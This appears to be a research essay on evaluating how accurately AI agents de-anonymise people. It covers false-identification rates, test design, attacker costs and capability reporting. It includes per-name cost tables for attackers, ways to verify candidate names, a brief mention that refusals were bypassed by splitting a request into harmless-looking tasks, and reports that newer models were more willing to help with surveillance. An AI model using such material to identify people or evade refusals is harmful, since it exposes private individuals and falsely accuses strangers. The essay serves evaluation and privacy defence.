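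The main remedy for people confirming a match because they already know the answer is procedural. The Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at any candidate, and that laboratories adopt blind verification. Thompson describes an experiment in which Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts the DNA results from a Georgia rape case without the background. Twelve excluded the convicted man as a source, four found the results inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analyst, who had known facts suggesting the man's guilt. The original analyst may have been an outlier, since one of the 17 reached the same conclusion blind. But with so much disagreement, background information could easily have changed the result.

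A second AI model that checks a name can have the same problem if it is told the first model's answer, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Of these causes, better numbers would probably do the least to stop police from treating a lead as proof. Detroit's search result already carried a warning. Osorio's complaint alleges that police policy in Florence, Kentucky, also allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, but that the detective relied on it alone. A precision figure might make such a warning harder to ignore, but an officer who doesn't ask whether a woman in Oklahoma was in Maryland is unlikely to use prior odds and a likelihood ratio to work out how likely a match is to be correct.

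Rules about what a search result can justify are more promising. Under its settlement with Robert Williams, the Detroit police department no longer lets officers request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar protection into law. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to name the wrong person, though the remaining searches may not be more reliable.

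In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came at an early stage and doesn't settle whether the detective did what Osorio alleges. If other courts follow it, police will need evidence independent of the match, such as proof that the suspect was in the city where the crime occurred.

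## Whether low precision makes an identification capability less dangerous

The arithmetic suggests that low precision mainly restrains attackers who are harmed by their own mistakes. Courts can make police look for evidence beyond a match, but no such rule applies to a stalker or a fraudster, who may be restrained only by the system's unreliability. One view is that this restraint is strong, because a precision of 90% in a closed-world test may fall to 8% in a real population, and a tool that is usually wrong is a weak capability. Closed-world figures would then exaggerate the threat. The opposing view is that attackers can check the names, work from a shortlist or accept the errors, while the people wrongly named suffer the harm.

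### What a correct name costs

At a precision of P, an attacker checks 1/P names on average for each correct one. That is 1.1 names at a precision of 90%, two at 50% and about 12 at 8%. The attacker also pays for queries that lead nowhere. Each query has a probability of π × recall of producing the right name, so the average cost is

> cost per correct name = cost per query / (π × recall) + cost per check / precision

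Suppose each query costs $2, which is within the range Lermen and colleagues reported. At 67% recall and 1% prevalence, an attacker runs about 150 queries and spends about $300 for each correct name, before checking which names are correct.

The table adds the cost of checking, at an assumed half hour per check and $40 an hour. It uses the Hacker News agent's recall and wrong-person rate, and an assumed false-identification rate of 0.074, which is probably optimistic.

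| Match prevalence | Queries per correct name | Cost of queries | Names to check | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | $3 | 1.1 | $22 | $25 |
| 10% | 15 | $30 | 2.1 | $42 | $72 |
| 1% | 150 | $300 | 12 | $240 | $540 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | $3,000 | 112 | $2,200 | $5,200 |

A total of $540 is too much for a name that will earn a fraudster $50, but a government would hardly notice it.

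In the test on Google's anonymised search data, d'Entremont and colleagues spent 283 hours, or about three hours for each match that Google confirmed. At the average EU labour cost, that is €105 per match. They think this is too little effort to deter anybody.

The €105 leaves out the cost of running Gemini and, more importantly, Google's work in checking the matches. Without Google, the team could not have reliably told which of its suspected matches were right. The €105 therefore bought one correct match mixed in with about 20 that were wrong or that Google couldn't settle. Another check that took 15 minutes a name would have added about five hours of work and €185 for each correct match.

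d'Entremont and colleagues report an older test in which a team spent 170 hours trying to identify 500 patients in an anonymised clinical study report. The team found six suspected matches, all of low confidence, at about 24 hours each. The search-data team, which used language models for much of the work, needed about nine minutes for each suspected match. The comparison is rough because the two datasets were very different, but language models seem to have greatly reduced the time it takes to produce a suspected match, though somebody still has to check whether it is right.

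### Whether attackers can check the names

Checking the proposed names can raise low precision. Suppose 8% of the names are right, and a check accepts every right name and one in ten wrong ones. About 47% of the accepted names would then be right. A second check of the same quality would raise this to about 90%, but only if it used different evidence from the first.

An attacker can sometimes buy better evidence. d'Entremont and colleagues describe a test for the UK's Office for National Statistics in which researchers tried to find 50 people in an anonymised survey. They correctly matched six using open information alone and 12 after adding commercial data, which cost only about £13 per target.

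In other cases, no outsider can check whether a match is correct. The US Census Bureau simulated an attack that reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census and matched them to names. The team behind the simulation concluded that the tables had exposed information about at least 52 million Americans, and potentially 179 million. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) argues that the attack is weak because the bureau would never confirm or deny a match, so a real attacker could not substantiate any of them.

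*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) defends the bureau's attack against published critiques, mostly on technical grounds. For example, it faults one critic for leaving important tables out of a small-scale reconstruction and for treating several possible solutions as a reason to ignore the re-identification results.

Even if the critique is right about confirmation, its argument applies only to attackers who have to convince someone else, such as a newspaper that wants to expose an official. A jealous former partner doesn't need proof. And if the bureau never confirms or denies a match, someone an attacker has wrongly named can't use the bureau's records to disprove the match.

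Other users can work from a shortlist. In the Reddit test over time, Lermen and colleagues found that a simple similarity search was bad at picking the right profile from 10,000 candidates, but put it among the top 15 for about 80% of queries. At most one of the 15 can be right, so the precision of such a list is about 5%, roughly the same as that of the suspected matches in the search-data test. Yet someone willing to read all 15 profiles would see the right one about four times out of five. Every query in this test had a match. If only one in ten did, about one in 190 of the listed profiles would be right.

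Companies that screen customers against sanctions lists deliberately work from low-precision results. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) describes a matching program with near-perfect recall and many false positives. OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and companies, sets the program's threshold low because it would rather have analysts review too many candidates than miss a true match. The paper also acknowledges that the analysts judge matches on incomplete evidence, so even professional reviewers can be wrong.

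### Four users

If a stalker is looking for one person, and that person has an account to find, the stalker's chance of success is the system's recall for people like the target. Precision across a population hardly matters. A stalker may also be willing to spend days checking candidates, so top-10 recall, the share of queries for which the right answer is among the ten highest-ranked candidates, is often a better measure of the danger than recall for the top candidate alone.

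A stalker who knows the target personally can also recognise details that no web search returns, such as a recent argument or a pet's name. d'Entremont and colleagues excluded attacks on friends and family, partly for ethical reasons, so their test doesn't measure this advantage. But personal knowledge doesn't make a check reliable. In the 2021 census test, staff mostly made claims about people they knew, and only about half of the claims were right.

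A false match has almost no consequences for the stalker. If the search started from a known person, the stalker may blame that person for a stranger's posts, which could be dangerous if the stalker is violent. If it started from an anonymous account, the stalker may begin stalking the wrong person.

**A fraudster.** Fraudsters are the best case for the view that low precision makes a capability weak, because they bear most of the cost of a false match. A wrongly named person receives a message full of somebody else's details and will probably ignore it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when such failures make an attack unprofitable. Attacking everybody pays only if

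> share of viable targets > C / (G + C)

A target is viable if attacking them would yield money. If 1% of people are viable, attacking people at random is profitable only if the net gain from a successful attack (G) is more than 99 times the cost of an attack (C).

A fraudster can do better by attacking only the most promising targets, but then misses many of the viable ones. In one of Herley's examples, where the gain is nine times the cost, the number of victims falls 24-fold when the viable share falls from 10% to 1%, because the attacker also has to become choosier. An attacker with a small budget has to be even more cautious, because someone who expects one success per 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of having none after the first 1,000.

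This protection depends on the price of a query. At $300 per correct name, a fraudster who succeeds with one in 20 of the people correctly named must take more than $6,000 from each victim to cover the cost of the queries. If the price of a query fell to 20 cents, that threshold would fall to $600. Herley points out that when an attack costs almost nothing, as with spam, any viable victims make it profitable. The useful measures for this kind of misuse are therefore precision and the cost per correct name, and testers have to update the cost as models get cheaper.

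Police can check names in ways that private attackers can't, for example by requiring a platform to hand over an account's registration details. But these checks can do harm. At a precision of 8%, a force that followed up every name would investigate about 11 innocent people for each writer it found. Some might have their homes searched or spend time in custody, as Brandon Mayfield did, before the police ruled them out. Most of this harm falls on the innocent people, and the force can still count the case as solved.

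For police use, the most important measure is precision at the prevalence in the force's own cases. The force also needs to know how often its checks clear people who were wrongly identified, and what happens to those people while the checks are under way.

A government could run the Hacker News agent on a platform with a million accounts for $2 million, at $2 an account. If 1% of the account owners were findable, it would get the 6,700 right names and 74,000 wrong ones calculated earlier. Checking each name for half an hour would take about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people, which a government that cared about accuracy could easily afford.

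A government that mainly wanted to frighten its critics might not bother to check whether its identifications were correct. Lermen and colleagues list a chilling effect on free speech among the possible harms of their methods. That effect depends on people's fear of exposure, which false accusations could increase.

The numbers of people wrongly and correctly named matter most here, and precision doesn't show how large they are. A sweep of 1,000 accounts would have the same 8% precision as a sweep of a million, but would produce 74 wrong names instead of 74,000.

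### Harm to the people wrongly named

When a system fails to find the right person, it can harm somebody else by naming them instead of naming nobody. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right person appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose them. In 81.6% of these cases, the model named a specific wrong person.

When the right person appeared in the results but the systems rejected or overlooked them, the systems named somebody else 81.6% of the time. Such failures were uncommon, since the systems identified the right person in 91.2% of the interviews where that person appeared in the results. If the 81.6% applies to all the remaining cases, the systems named a specific wrong person in about 7% of those interviews. The 81.6% is also not a false-identification rate, because the test was closed-world.

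Wen and Li conclude that a defence that redirects an attacker to an unrelated person "shifts the harm rather than removing it". By the same reasoning, they withheld the names they had inferred in their own work on Anthropic's real interviews, partly because some might belong to people unconnected to them.

"Shifts" is a fair description of a closed-world test, where every wrong name replaces a right one, but it understates the harm in a population where most people have no match. If a system names someone as the author of an untraceable writer's posts, the mistake adds harm without sparing the writer, whom the system could not have identified anyway. At a prevalence of 1%, nearly all the wrong names in the government's sweep would add harm in this way.

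Not every wrong name harms the person named. The attacker may check it and move on, and the person may never find out. The number of wrong names is therefore an upper limit on the number of people harmed by misidentification, just as the number of right names is an upper limit on the number harmed by being correctly identified.

### Counting only correct matches

Researchers who assess the privacy of published data usually count only correct matches. *Assessing the protection provided by misclassification-based disclosure limitation methods for survey microdata* (2010) defines the identification risk for a record as the probability that an observed match is correct. For a whole file, it uses the expected number of correct matches among people whose combination of characteristics is unique in the sample. Deliberately misclassifying some of the data makes more of an intruder's matches wrong,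 so the measured risk falls.

This makes sense for a statistics office, which has promised to keep its respondents' answers confidential, because a false match reveals nobody's answers. d'Entremont and colleagues also assess successful disclosure, but they write that incorrect claims can cause harm too. Incorrect claims far outnumbered correct ones in their test. Of the 6,878 fragments of search history in the suspected matches, Google attributed 223 to the person the team had named and 4,555 to somebody else.

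The practice suits evaluations of AI systems poorly, because the system itself produces the false names. A statistics office can reasonably say that it isn't responsible for an intruder's bad guesses, but an AI developer would find this much harder to say when its own model makes the guess and presents it as an answer.

The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of someone who estimates a homeowner's income from the price of the house. The estimate is the homeowner's personal data even if it is wrong. By the same reasoning, a false claim that someone wrote an anonymous post is information about that person.

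Counting only correct matches can also make a defence look better than it is. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in 143 interviews with plausible false ones, which cut average identification accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. This helps protect the interviewees, but the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the systems named no one or named other people who fitted the false details.

Their test of an instruction not to identify anybody, on the same 143 interviews, gives enough detail to separate the two:

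| System | Interviews in which it named somebody | Right person among the names | Only wrong people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with search | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, without search | 122 | 9 | 113 |
| All 12 configurations (1,716 attempts) | 727 | 370 | 357 |

GPT-4.1 Mini named only wrong people in 79% of the interviews. Measuring only correct identifications leaves this out and makes both GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek look nearly harmless, at 6% and 2%.

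Precision can't replace the two separate counts either. In the search-data test, the reviewed and unreviewed matches had different targets, so the table counts both per 10,000 people targeted:

| | Confirmed matches | Rejected matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human review | 4.5 | 24 | 11.3% |
| Without human review | 12 | 164 | 5.2% |

The version without review was less precise, but it was more dangerous both to the people it identified correctly and to those it identified falsely. It found almost three times as many people per target as the version with review, and it wrongly attributed searches to about seven times as many. Precision is a ratio, so it can fall while both harms grow. Readers would need separate figures for correct and false identifications to see that increase.

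## Designing a test that can support a claim about real populations

A tester can count false identifications only by including *unmatched queries*, which have no true match. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for biometric tests, requires every identification test to include people who are not in the database. The number of unmatched queries a tester needs depends on how rare matches are in the population the claim is about.

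### How many unmatched queries a test needs

A test without errors doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. If a system falsely identifies a share p of unmatched queries, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in n independent ones. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after an error-free run the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. In an example from *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, 300 independent comparisons without an error show that the error rate is probably 1% or less.

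To apply the rule, a tester first works out the highest false-identification rate that the claim allows. Rearranging the precision formula, with P as the precision the tester wants to show, gives

> highest acceptable false-identification rate = π × (recall × (1 − P) / P − wrong-person rate) / (1 − π)

The table assumes a recall of 50%, no wrong-person errors and a goal of 90% precision.

| Match prevalence | Highest acceptable false-identification rate | Unmatched queries needed if the system makes no errors | If it makes one error |
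|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 160 | 490 | 770 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,800 | 5,300 | 8,500 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 18,000 | 54,000 | 85,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 180,000 | 540,000 | 850,000 |

Halving the recall doubles these numbers. Wrong-person errors also raise them, because they count toward the same error allowance. With a wrong-person rate of 3%, the 5,300 becomes about 11,600. Above 5.6%, no number of unmatched queries could support the claim, because wrong-person errors alone would push precision below 90%. The Hacker News agent had almost no allowance left, since its precision was barely 90% when everybody had a match.

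These are minimum sizes, and a good system could easily fail a test this small. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of an error-free run. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 28 times lower than the limit. Measuring the rate requires a test large enough to produce errors. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* gives a *rule of 30*, which says that with at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At a rate of 1 in 1,800, that takes about 53,000 unmatched queries.

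Both rules assume that errors are independent. ISO/IEC warns that they overstate how certain a result is, partly because some people cause more errors than others. Ten queries from each of 100 people therefore provide less evidence than one query from each of 1,000.

Cost limits tests of agents that search the web. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on their agent experiments, at $1 to $4 per profile. At those prices, 5,300 unmatched queries would cost $5,300 to $21,000, and 54,000 would cost $54,000 to $216,000. An AI developer could afford either, but many academic groups could not.

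### The claim about one match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues reported that recall would be at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 had a match. Their 5,000 unmatched queries are far too few to establish this. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's formula and sample sizes.

At that prevalence, the claim requires a false-identification rate of no more than about one in a million. But an error-free run on 5,000 unmatched queries shows only that the rate is probably below 6 in 10,000. If the rate were 6 in 10,000, the system would give about 600 wrong names for every nine right ones, a precision of 1.5%. Supporting the claim would take about three million unmatched queries without an error.

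The same limit can explain why recall seems to stop falling as matches become rarer, converging to around 9% according to the caption of the paper's graph. At 9% recall, a single false identification among the 5,000 unmatched queries would push precision below 90% at any prevalence under about 2%. Below that prevalence, the system can reach 90% precision only at a threshold where it made no false identifications in the test. When the measured false identification rate is zero, prevalence doesn't affect the calculated precision, so the recall curve has to be flat, and the calculation would give 9% recall even at a prevalence of one in a billion.

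Any system can reach a measured rate of zero this way, because the threshold can be set just above the highest score among the same unmatched queries used to measure the rate. A new unmatched query would have a 1 in 5,001 chance of scoring higher than all 5,000 others. At that rate, precision would be about 4%.

Comparing 5,000 queries with 10,000 candidates gives 50 million comparisons, but these may not be enough to measure a rate of one in a million, because comparisons that share a query are not independent. ISO/IEC says that the number of people matters more than the number of trials.

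The claim may still be true, since the test results are compatible with a true precision of either 2% or 99%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates vary widely at low prevalence and that accurate ones would require many more runs, which they considered too expensive. They also left out their strongest system and call their broader conclusion a conjecture. Their heading for the result is much firmer: "LLMs confidently deanonymize many users even if true matches are extremely rare." If wrong-person errors were negligible, an error-free run on 5,000 unmatched queries would support 90% precision at 9% recall at a prevalence of about 6% or higher.

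### Where the right answers come from

More queries help only if the tester knows the right answer to each one. Each source of answers has its own bias, and most involve people who never agreed to take part.

Openly linked accounts provide real pairs from two platforms. They leave out people who take care to stay anonymous, so measured recall is probably too high. The published links can also be incomplete. In the LinkedIn experiment, eight people had linked more than one Hacker News account, and Lermen and colleagues found four more accounts from clues such as matching names and employers. If they had missed one of these accounts, the test could have counted a correct answer as an error. The test reveals no new links, because the owners had already published them, but it gathers people's posts into profiles without asking them. The researchers kept the profiles and their code private.

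Splitting one person's history works for people who have never linked their accounts, and it can supply thousands of pairs. However, the two parts are probably too similar, and the sample loses people who seldom post. The ethical concerns are somewhat greater than with linked accounts, because these users may believe they are anonymous, and a profile can combine an illness, a home town and a job.

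Both methods assume that everybody else in the pool is a wrong answer, which isn't always true. An unmatched Reddit user might have a second account in the pool, and the test would then count a correct match as a false identification. Even carefully maintained databases have this problem. In *Fixing Class C FNIR Values for Recent Algorithms*, Fiumara (2026) writes that NIST suspected its fingerprint test data listed some people under more than one identifier. NIST accidentally published results from a trial analysis that left out the affected searches, then restored the earlier figures until it could review the images. When a claim depends on an error rate of one in a million, identity errors in the test data could easily outnumber the system's own errors.

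Synthetic text gives the tester the most control. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* rejects artificial images, while the newer ISO/IEC standard allows them if the tester justifies their use and reports the results separately. Both warn that artificial data can favour systems that model the data the same way the generating program does. An OpenAI model wrote the interviews for Wen and Li, so OpenAI's models might have had an advantage in identifying the interviewees. Any advantage was probably small, because only one of the five best configurations used an OpenAI model. Synthetic interviews also raise an ethical problem because they attribute invented statements to real people. Wen and Li therefore withhold the transcripts and are designing a hosted service that would let other researchers run the test.

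Volunteers can consent to the test, disclose accounts nobody else knows about, and confirm or reject any name the system gives. But *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that people with the strongest objections to a technology are unlikely to volunteer. In an identification test, these are probably the people who would lose most from exposure. Volunteers may also write differently if they know about the test, so it is better to use posts they wrote before joining.

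Participants' consent has to cover attempts to identify them. Anthropic's interviewees had agreed to have their transcripts released, but Li points out that the company has not disclosed the full consent process. Someone can agree to publication without agreeing to let researchers search for their name. Volunteers also can't consent on behalf of strangers whom the system names by mistake.

A company that holds the data can check matches for people who really are anonymous. d'Entremont and colleagues had Google do this because unverified matches can be "optimistically misleading". If Google had also counted how many of the 98,501 targets were in the data, the team could have calculated recall. A platform could also draw a random sample of its own accounts and check how many of the owners have a public page. That would measure the match prevalence, which none of the other sources can do well.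 However, outsiders have to trust the company, and the test can raise serious ethical concerns. d'Entremont and colleagues compiled details such as employment history, hobbies and travel for people who had not volunteered, and their ethics board restricted how they could run the test.

Some researchers treat the answers from an earlier attack as the correct ones. Li and colleagues tested ways of anonymising text on the 53 real interviews that an earlier search had re-identified, and experts had reviewed the answers. This is reasonable for comparing defences, but as a test of capability it would mainly measure agreement with the earlier attack. If that attack had named the wrong member of a research team, a system would lose a point for naming the right one.

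Split histories are the most practical source of many unmatched queries. A smaller test with volunteers or a data holder could then show whether the error rates are similar for people who try to stay anonymous.

### Adding unmatched queries and near matches

The easiest way to make an unmatched query is to remove the right person from the pool. The tester takes one person out, searches for them among everybody else, puts them back and repeats this for the next person. ISO/IEC calls this the *jack-knife* approach. It would add 5,000 unmatched queries to a test with 5,000 matched ones. Because the text stays the same, any change in the system's behaviour comes from removing the right person.

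People who have no match may write differently, however, so a test also needs some people who were never in the pool. They should meet the same selection rules as everyone else. ISO/IEC excludes people whom the system failed to enrol, for example because their fingerprints were unreadable. The equivalent here would be accounts with almost no text. If a test included them, the system would name nobody for most of them, and its false-identification rate would look better than it is. Lermen and colleagues avoided this by requiring a long posting history from both groups.

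The system must also be able to answer that no candidate matches. In the Reddit test, the question was which candidate, "if any", was the same person, but the model had to answer with a number from the shortlist. It could not reject the whole list, so only the confidence threshold could prevent a false identification.

Removing the right person leaves the closest lookalikes in the pool, but a pool of 10,000 people may not contain any very close ones. A tester can search a much larger collection for the candidates most similar to each query and add only those to the pool. If the system passes a shortlist to a language model, these are the candidates that would have reached the model in a search of the full collection. The test can imitate a search of a million people without running the model on a million profiles. A test of several systems needs lookalikes from each system's own search, because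 a pool built with one system's search would be unfairly hard for that system.

Evaluators should count false matches between relatives or colleagues separately. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* excludes identical twins from false match rates because their biometric features are unusually similar. In a test of identifying people from text, excluding colleagues who work on the same project would hide one of the most likely causes of wrongful identification.

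Scoring has to be strict enough to tell such people apart. Wen and Li allow for misspellings by accepting any name similar enough to the right one, but their threshold is loose enough to accept "Joan Smith" for "John Smith". This probably makes little difference when wrong candidates have unrelated names, but it could matter a great deal in a test that deliberately includes relatives.

To measure the effect of pool size, a tester can run the same queries against nested pools, where each pool contains all the smaller ones. Lermen and colleagues did this with three random draws for each size, but only for queries with a match. To measure how quickly false identifications increase, the tester also has to run the unmatched queries against every pool.

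### Fixing the threshold in advance

A tester should choose the threshold on one group of people, then apply it unchanged to another. ISO/IEC bars anyone whose data was used to develop or tune a system from taking part in its test. Lermen and colleagues used separate groups for development and testing, but calculated recall at 90% precision from the test results, which a real operator could not do. If a threshold chosen to give 90% precision on the first group gives 84% on the second, 84% is the better estimate of what an operator would get.

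The tester also has to choose a threshold that suits the prevalence in the claim. They can do this with the precision formula, but only if the first group includes enough unmatched queries to measure the low error rate needed when matches are rare.

### Refusals and memorised answers

Refusals to identify people reduce both recall and the false-identification rate. If a model refuses half of all queries at random, both rates are half of what they would be for someone who bypasses the refusals, while precision stays the same. Li bypassed them by dividing the request into harmless-looking tasks. A tester needs to count refusals separately and calculate recall and the false-identification rate with and without them.

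Search logs can help separate refusals from uncertainty. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the right name appeared in the search results in 37% of the attempts where the models gave no name. In 58% of those attempts, the answer still described the person, for example by occupation and institution. A name in the search results doesn't prove that the model recognised it as the answer, so logs can only suggest how much ability a refusal hides. A developer can get stronger evidence by running the same queries on a version of the model without safety training.

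Model refusals can also remove people before a test begins. Lermen and colleagues dropped 83 users because a model flagged their posts as inappropriate and refused to summarise them. That is too few to change the results much, but people who write about taboo subjects may be especially vulnerable to exposure. ISO/IEC requires testers to set exclusion rules in advance and to report how many samples they exclude.

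Memorised information causes a different problem. Running each query with web search on and off gives a rough measure of how much a model has memorised. Wen and Li also looked at when the right name first appeared, and found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash sometimes searched for it before it had appeared in any result. Without web search, the models still got about 80% of these cases right, compared with only 25% and 18%, respectively, of the cases where they had first found the name in search results. Roughly half of each model's successes came from memory.

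Whether the result applies to other people depends on what the model remembers. A model that knows a professor's career from its training data will probably know the careers of other equally prominent professors, so its success with one is evidence about the rest. But a model may have memorised the link that the tester deleted. The Hacker News users had published their LinkedIn addresses, so a model trained on those pages could have seen the links that the researchers later removed. Success based on memorised links is weak evidence that the model could identify people who never published one.

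Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but not on LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memory alone can't explain their results because models did better with more reasoning. This is only weak evidence, since reasoning can also help a model recall what it has memorised. A better test would compare people who published their links before the model's training cutoff with people who did so afterwards. If the model did equally well on both groups, memorised links would be an unlikely explanation.

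### When nobody can prove that a match is missing

A tester can check whether someone is in a fixed pool, but a failed search of the open web doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. The relevant page might be in another language or missing from one search engine's index, or somebody might publish a new one the following week. Testers therefore need a substitute for proof of absence, and there are at least three.

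One way to find unmatched queries is to search for people whose names are already known. A volunteer gives the tester their name, and several people look for public pages that connect it to the details in the volunteer's posts. Their task is much easier than the system's, because they know whom to look for. If they find nothing, the system probably can't identify the volunteer either, and the tester can treat the query as unmatched. This method uses people who really do have little public information about them, but it is slow and depends on volunteers.

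A tester can also hide the right person's pages. Wen and Li did this to a small extent when they blocked results from r/IAmA. A similar filter could remove every page that names the person while leaving the lookalikes in place. The earlier experiment that deleted passages from a Wikipedia search tool worked similarly. A filter will miss pages that misspell the name or identify the person without it, and it can't remove what the model has memorised. If the system still gives the right name, the tester should record that separately, because it isn't a false identification. People whose pages are hidden are still unusually prominent, so they may not represent people who never had a page.

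The tester can be sure that no match exists only when the person is invented. Invented people are also easy to generate by the tens of thousands. But an invented life may contain contradictions, such as a job at a company with no office in the right town, and a careful system might name nobody for that reason, which would not apply to a real person. But when Wen and Li replaced true details with false ones, several reasoning models dismissed the conflicts as transcription errors and kept the same candidate. Any name that a system gives for an invented person belongs to an uninvolved stranger, so the tester has to keep those names private.

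Using more than one of these methods would show how much the false-identification rate depends on the method. If a system named somebody for 1% of invented people but 8% of people whose pages the tester had hidden, a claim based on the 1% rate would need evidence that real people without a match resemble the invented ones.

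## What a capability report should state

Even a well-designed test will mislead readers if the developer publishes only its most impressive figure. AI developers' system cards have so far contained little about identification.

### What system cards report now

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them includes a test of "tracking and surveillance" in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. A separate test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and its subjects include profiling dissidents and activists.

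These tests measure whether the model agrees to help, with conversations as the denominator. Graders would presumably mark a model down equally for naming the right person or the wrong one. The scores are still useful as a warning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a decline in the same area. Both results suggest that the newer models were more willing to help with surveillance, but not that they were better at it. Comparisons over a longer period are harder because Anthropic changed the set of conversations in mid-2026, when it tested Claude Sonnet 5.

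Anthropic also measures a model's ability to run influence campaigns. It has a version of the model with reduced safety training plan and run a simulated covert operation, then scores its effectiveness. A developer could test identification in the same way.

The tables of contents of the Fable 5.1 card and of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 list capability tests in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy. Neither has a heading for re-identification or geolocation, but Anthropic may have run a small test without giving it its own heading.

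OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For Google, the best overview is a 2025 comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It groups the companies' tests into biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, and scheming. Identification is not one of these categories, but the institute chose them, and the comparison covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Google's 2026 models.

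Developers have a reason to measure identification accuracy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 is a good precedent for reporting base rates. OpenAI first tested the model on difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It then ran the model on a broadly representative sample of de-identified conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That is about one violation per 2,100 outputs.

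OpenAI considered the prompts in its bias test about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so it simply divided the score by ten. No fixed divisor would work for identification, because the right correction depends on prevalence and on the false-identification rate, which differs from system to system.

### Rules worth borrowing

The ISO/IEC standard for biometric tests is the closest model for an identification report, with rules on unmatched queries, exclusions and tuning data. Biometric reports also give the database size and the threshold along with each false-identification rate, since changing either one changes the rate. For an agent that searches the web, testers have to replace the database size with a description of what the agent could search.

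Medicine has the same problem with base rates. Doctors call precision the *positive predictive value*. A test can work well on patients a specialist already suspects have a disease, yet most of its positive results can be wrong in mass screening. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, therefore has researchers publish a full table of test results against true diagnoses. Readers can use the table to calculate the error rates and then the predictive value for their own patients.

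STARD also covers how researchers recruited people, whether they fixed the threshold in advance, what they did with inconclusive results, and what other conditions the people without the disease had. The last item matters because a test for pneumonia will seem more accurate if everyone in the comparison group is healthy than if half of them have bronchitis. In an identification test, the people with bronchitis correspond to lookalikes in the candidate pool. STARD-AI, which Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, adds items about the data behind an AI test and about differences in accuracy between groups of patients.

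STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard for how AI developers report dangerous capability evaluations. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain which threat the test relates to, how they got the right answers, which version of the model they tested, and how uncertain the scores are. But it was written for questions that normally have a right answer, so a developer could report all of this for a closed-world identification test and still not measure the false-identification rate.

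NIST's voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, from January 2026, is more general. It advises evaluators to quantify their uncertainty and limit their claims to what the benchmark supports. An evaluator who followed that advice could not present closed-world precision as a fact about the general public.

### A minimum set of figures

The set below is a proposal, not an existing standard. Most of it comes from the rules above, and the last column shows where.

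| What to state | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | It estimates the risk of exposure for people the system could find | ISO/IEC (as the miss rate), STARD (as sensitivity) |
| Wrong-person rate | It limits precision even when everybody has a match | Proposal; a biometric miss rate can combine these errors with abstentions |
| False-identification rate, with a 95% interval | It largely determines precision when matches are rare | ISO/IEC for the rate, STARD for the interval |
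| Pool size and make-up | A larger pool, or one with more lookalikes, produces more false identifications | ISO/IEC for size; make-up adapted from STARD |
| Match prevalence in the test | The precision observed in the test applies only at that prevalence | STARD, through the full table of results |
| Threshold, and how the tester chose it | A threshold chosen after seeing the results makes the system look better than it is | ISO/IEC and STARD |
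| Source of the people and of the right answers | People who are easy to find raise recall | STARD and STREAM |
| Model version, tools and refusals | A refusal can hide an ability | STREAM for the version and safeguards; separate refusal counts are a proposal |
| Precision, and numbers of right and wrong names, at prevalences of 100%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% | Readers can find the row closest to the use they are worried about | Proposal |

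The simplest way to provide the first three rates is to print the counts behind them. An identification test needs a table with three columns, for naming the right person, the wrong person and nobody, whereas a medical test usually needs only two, for positive and negative.

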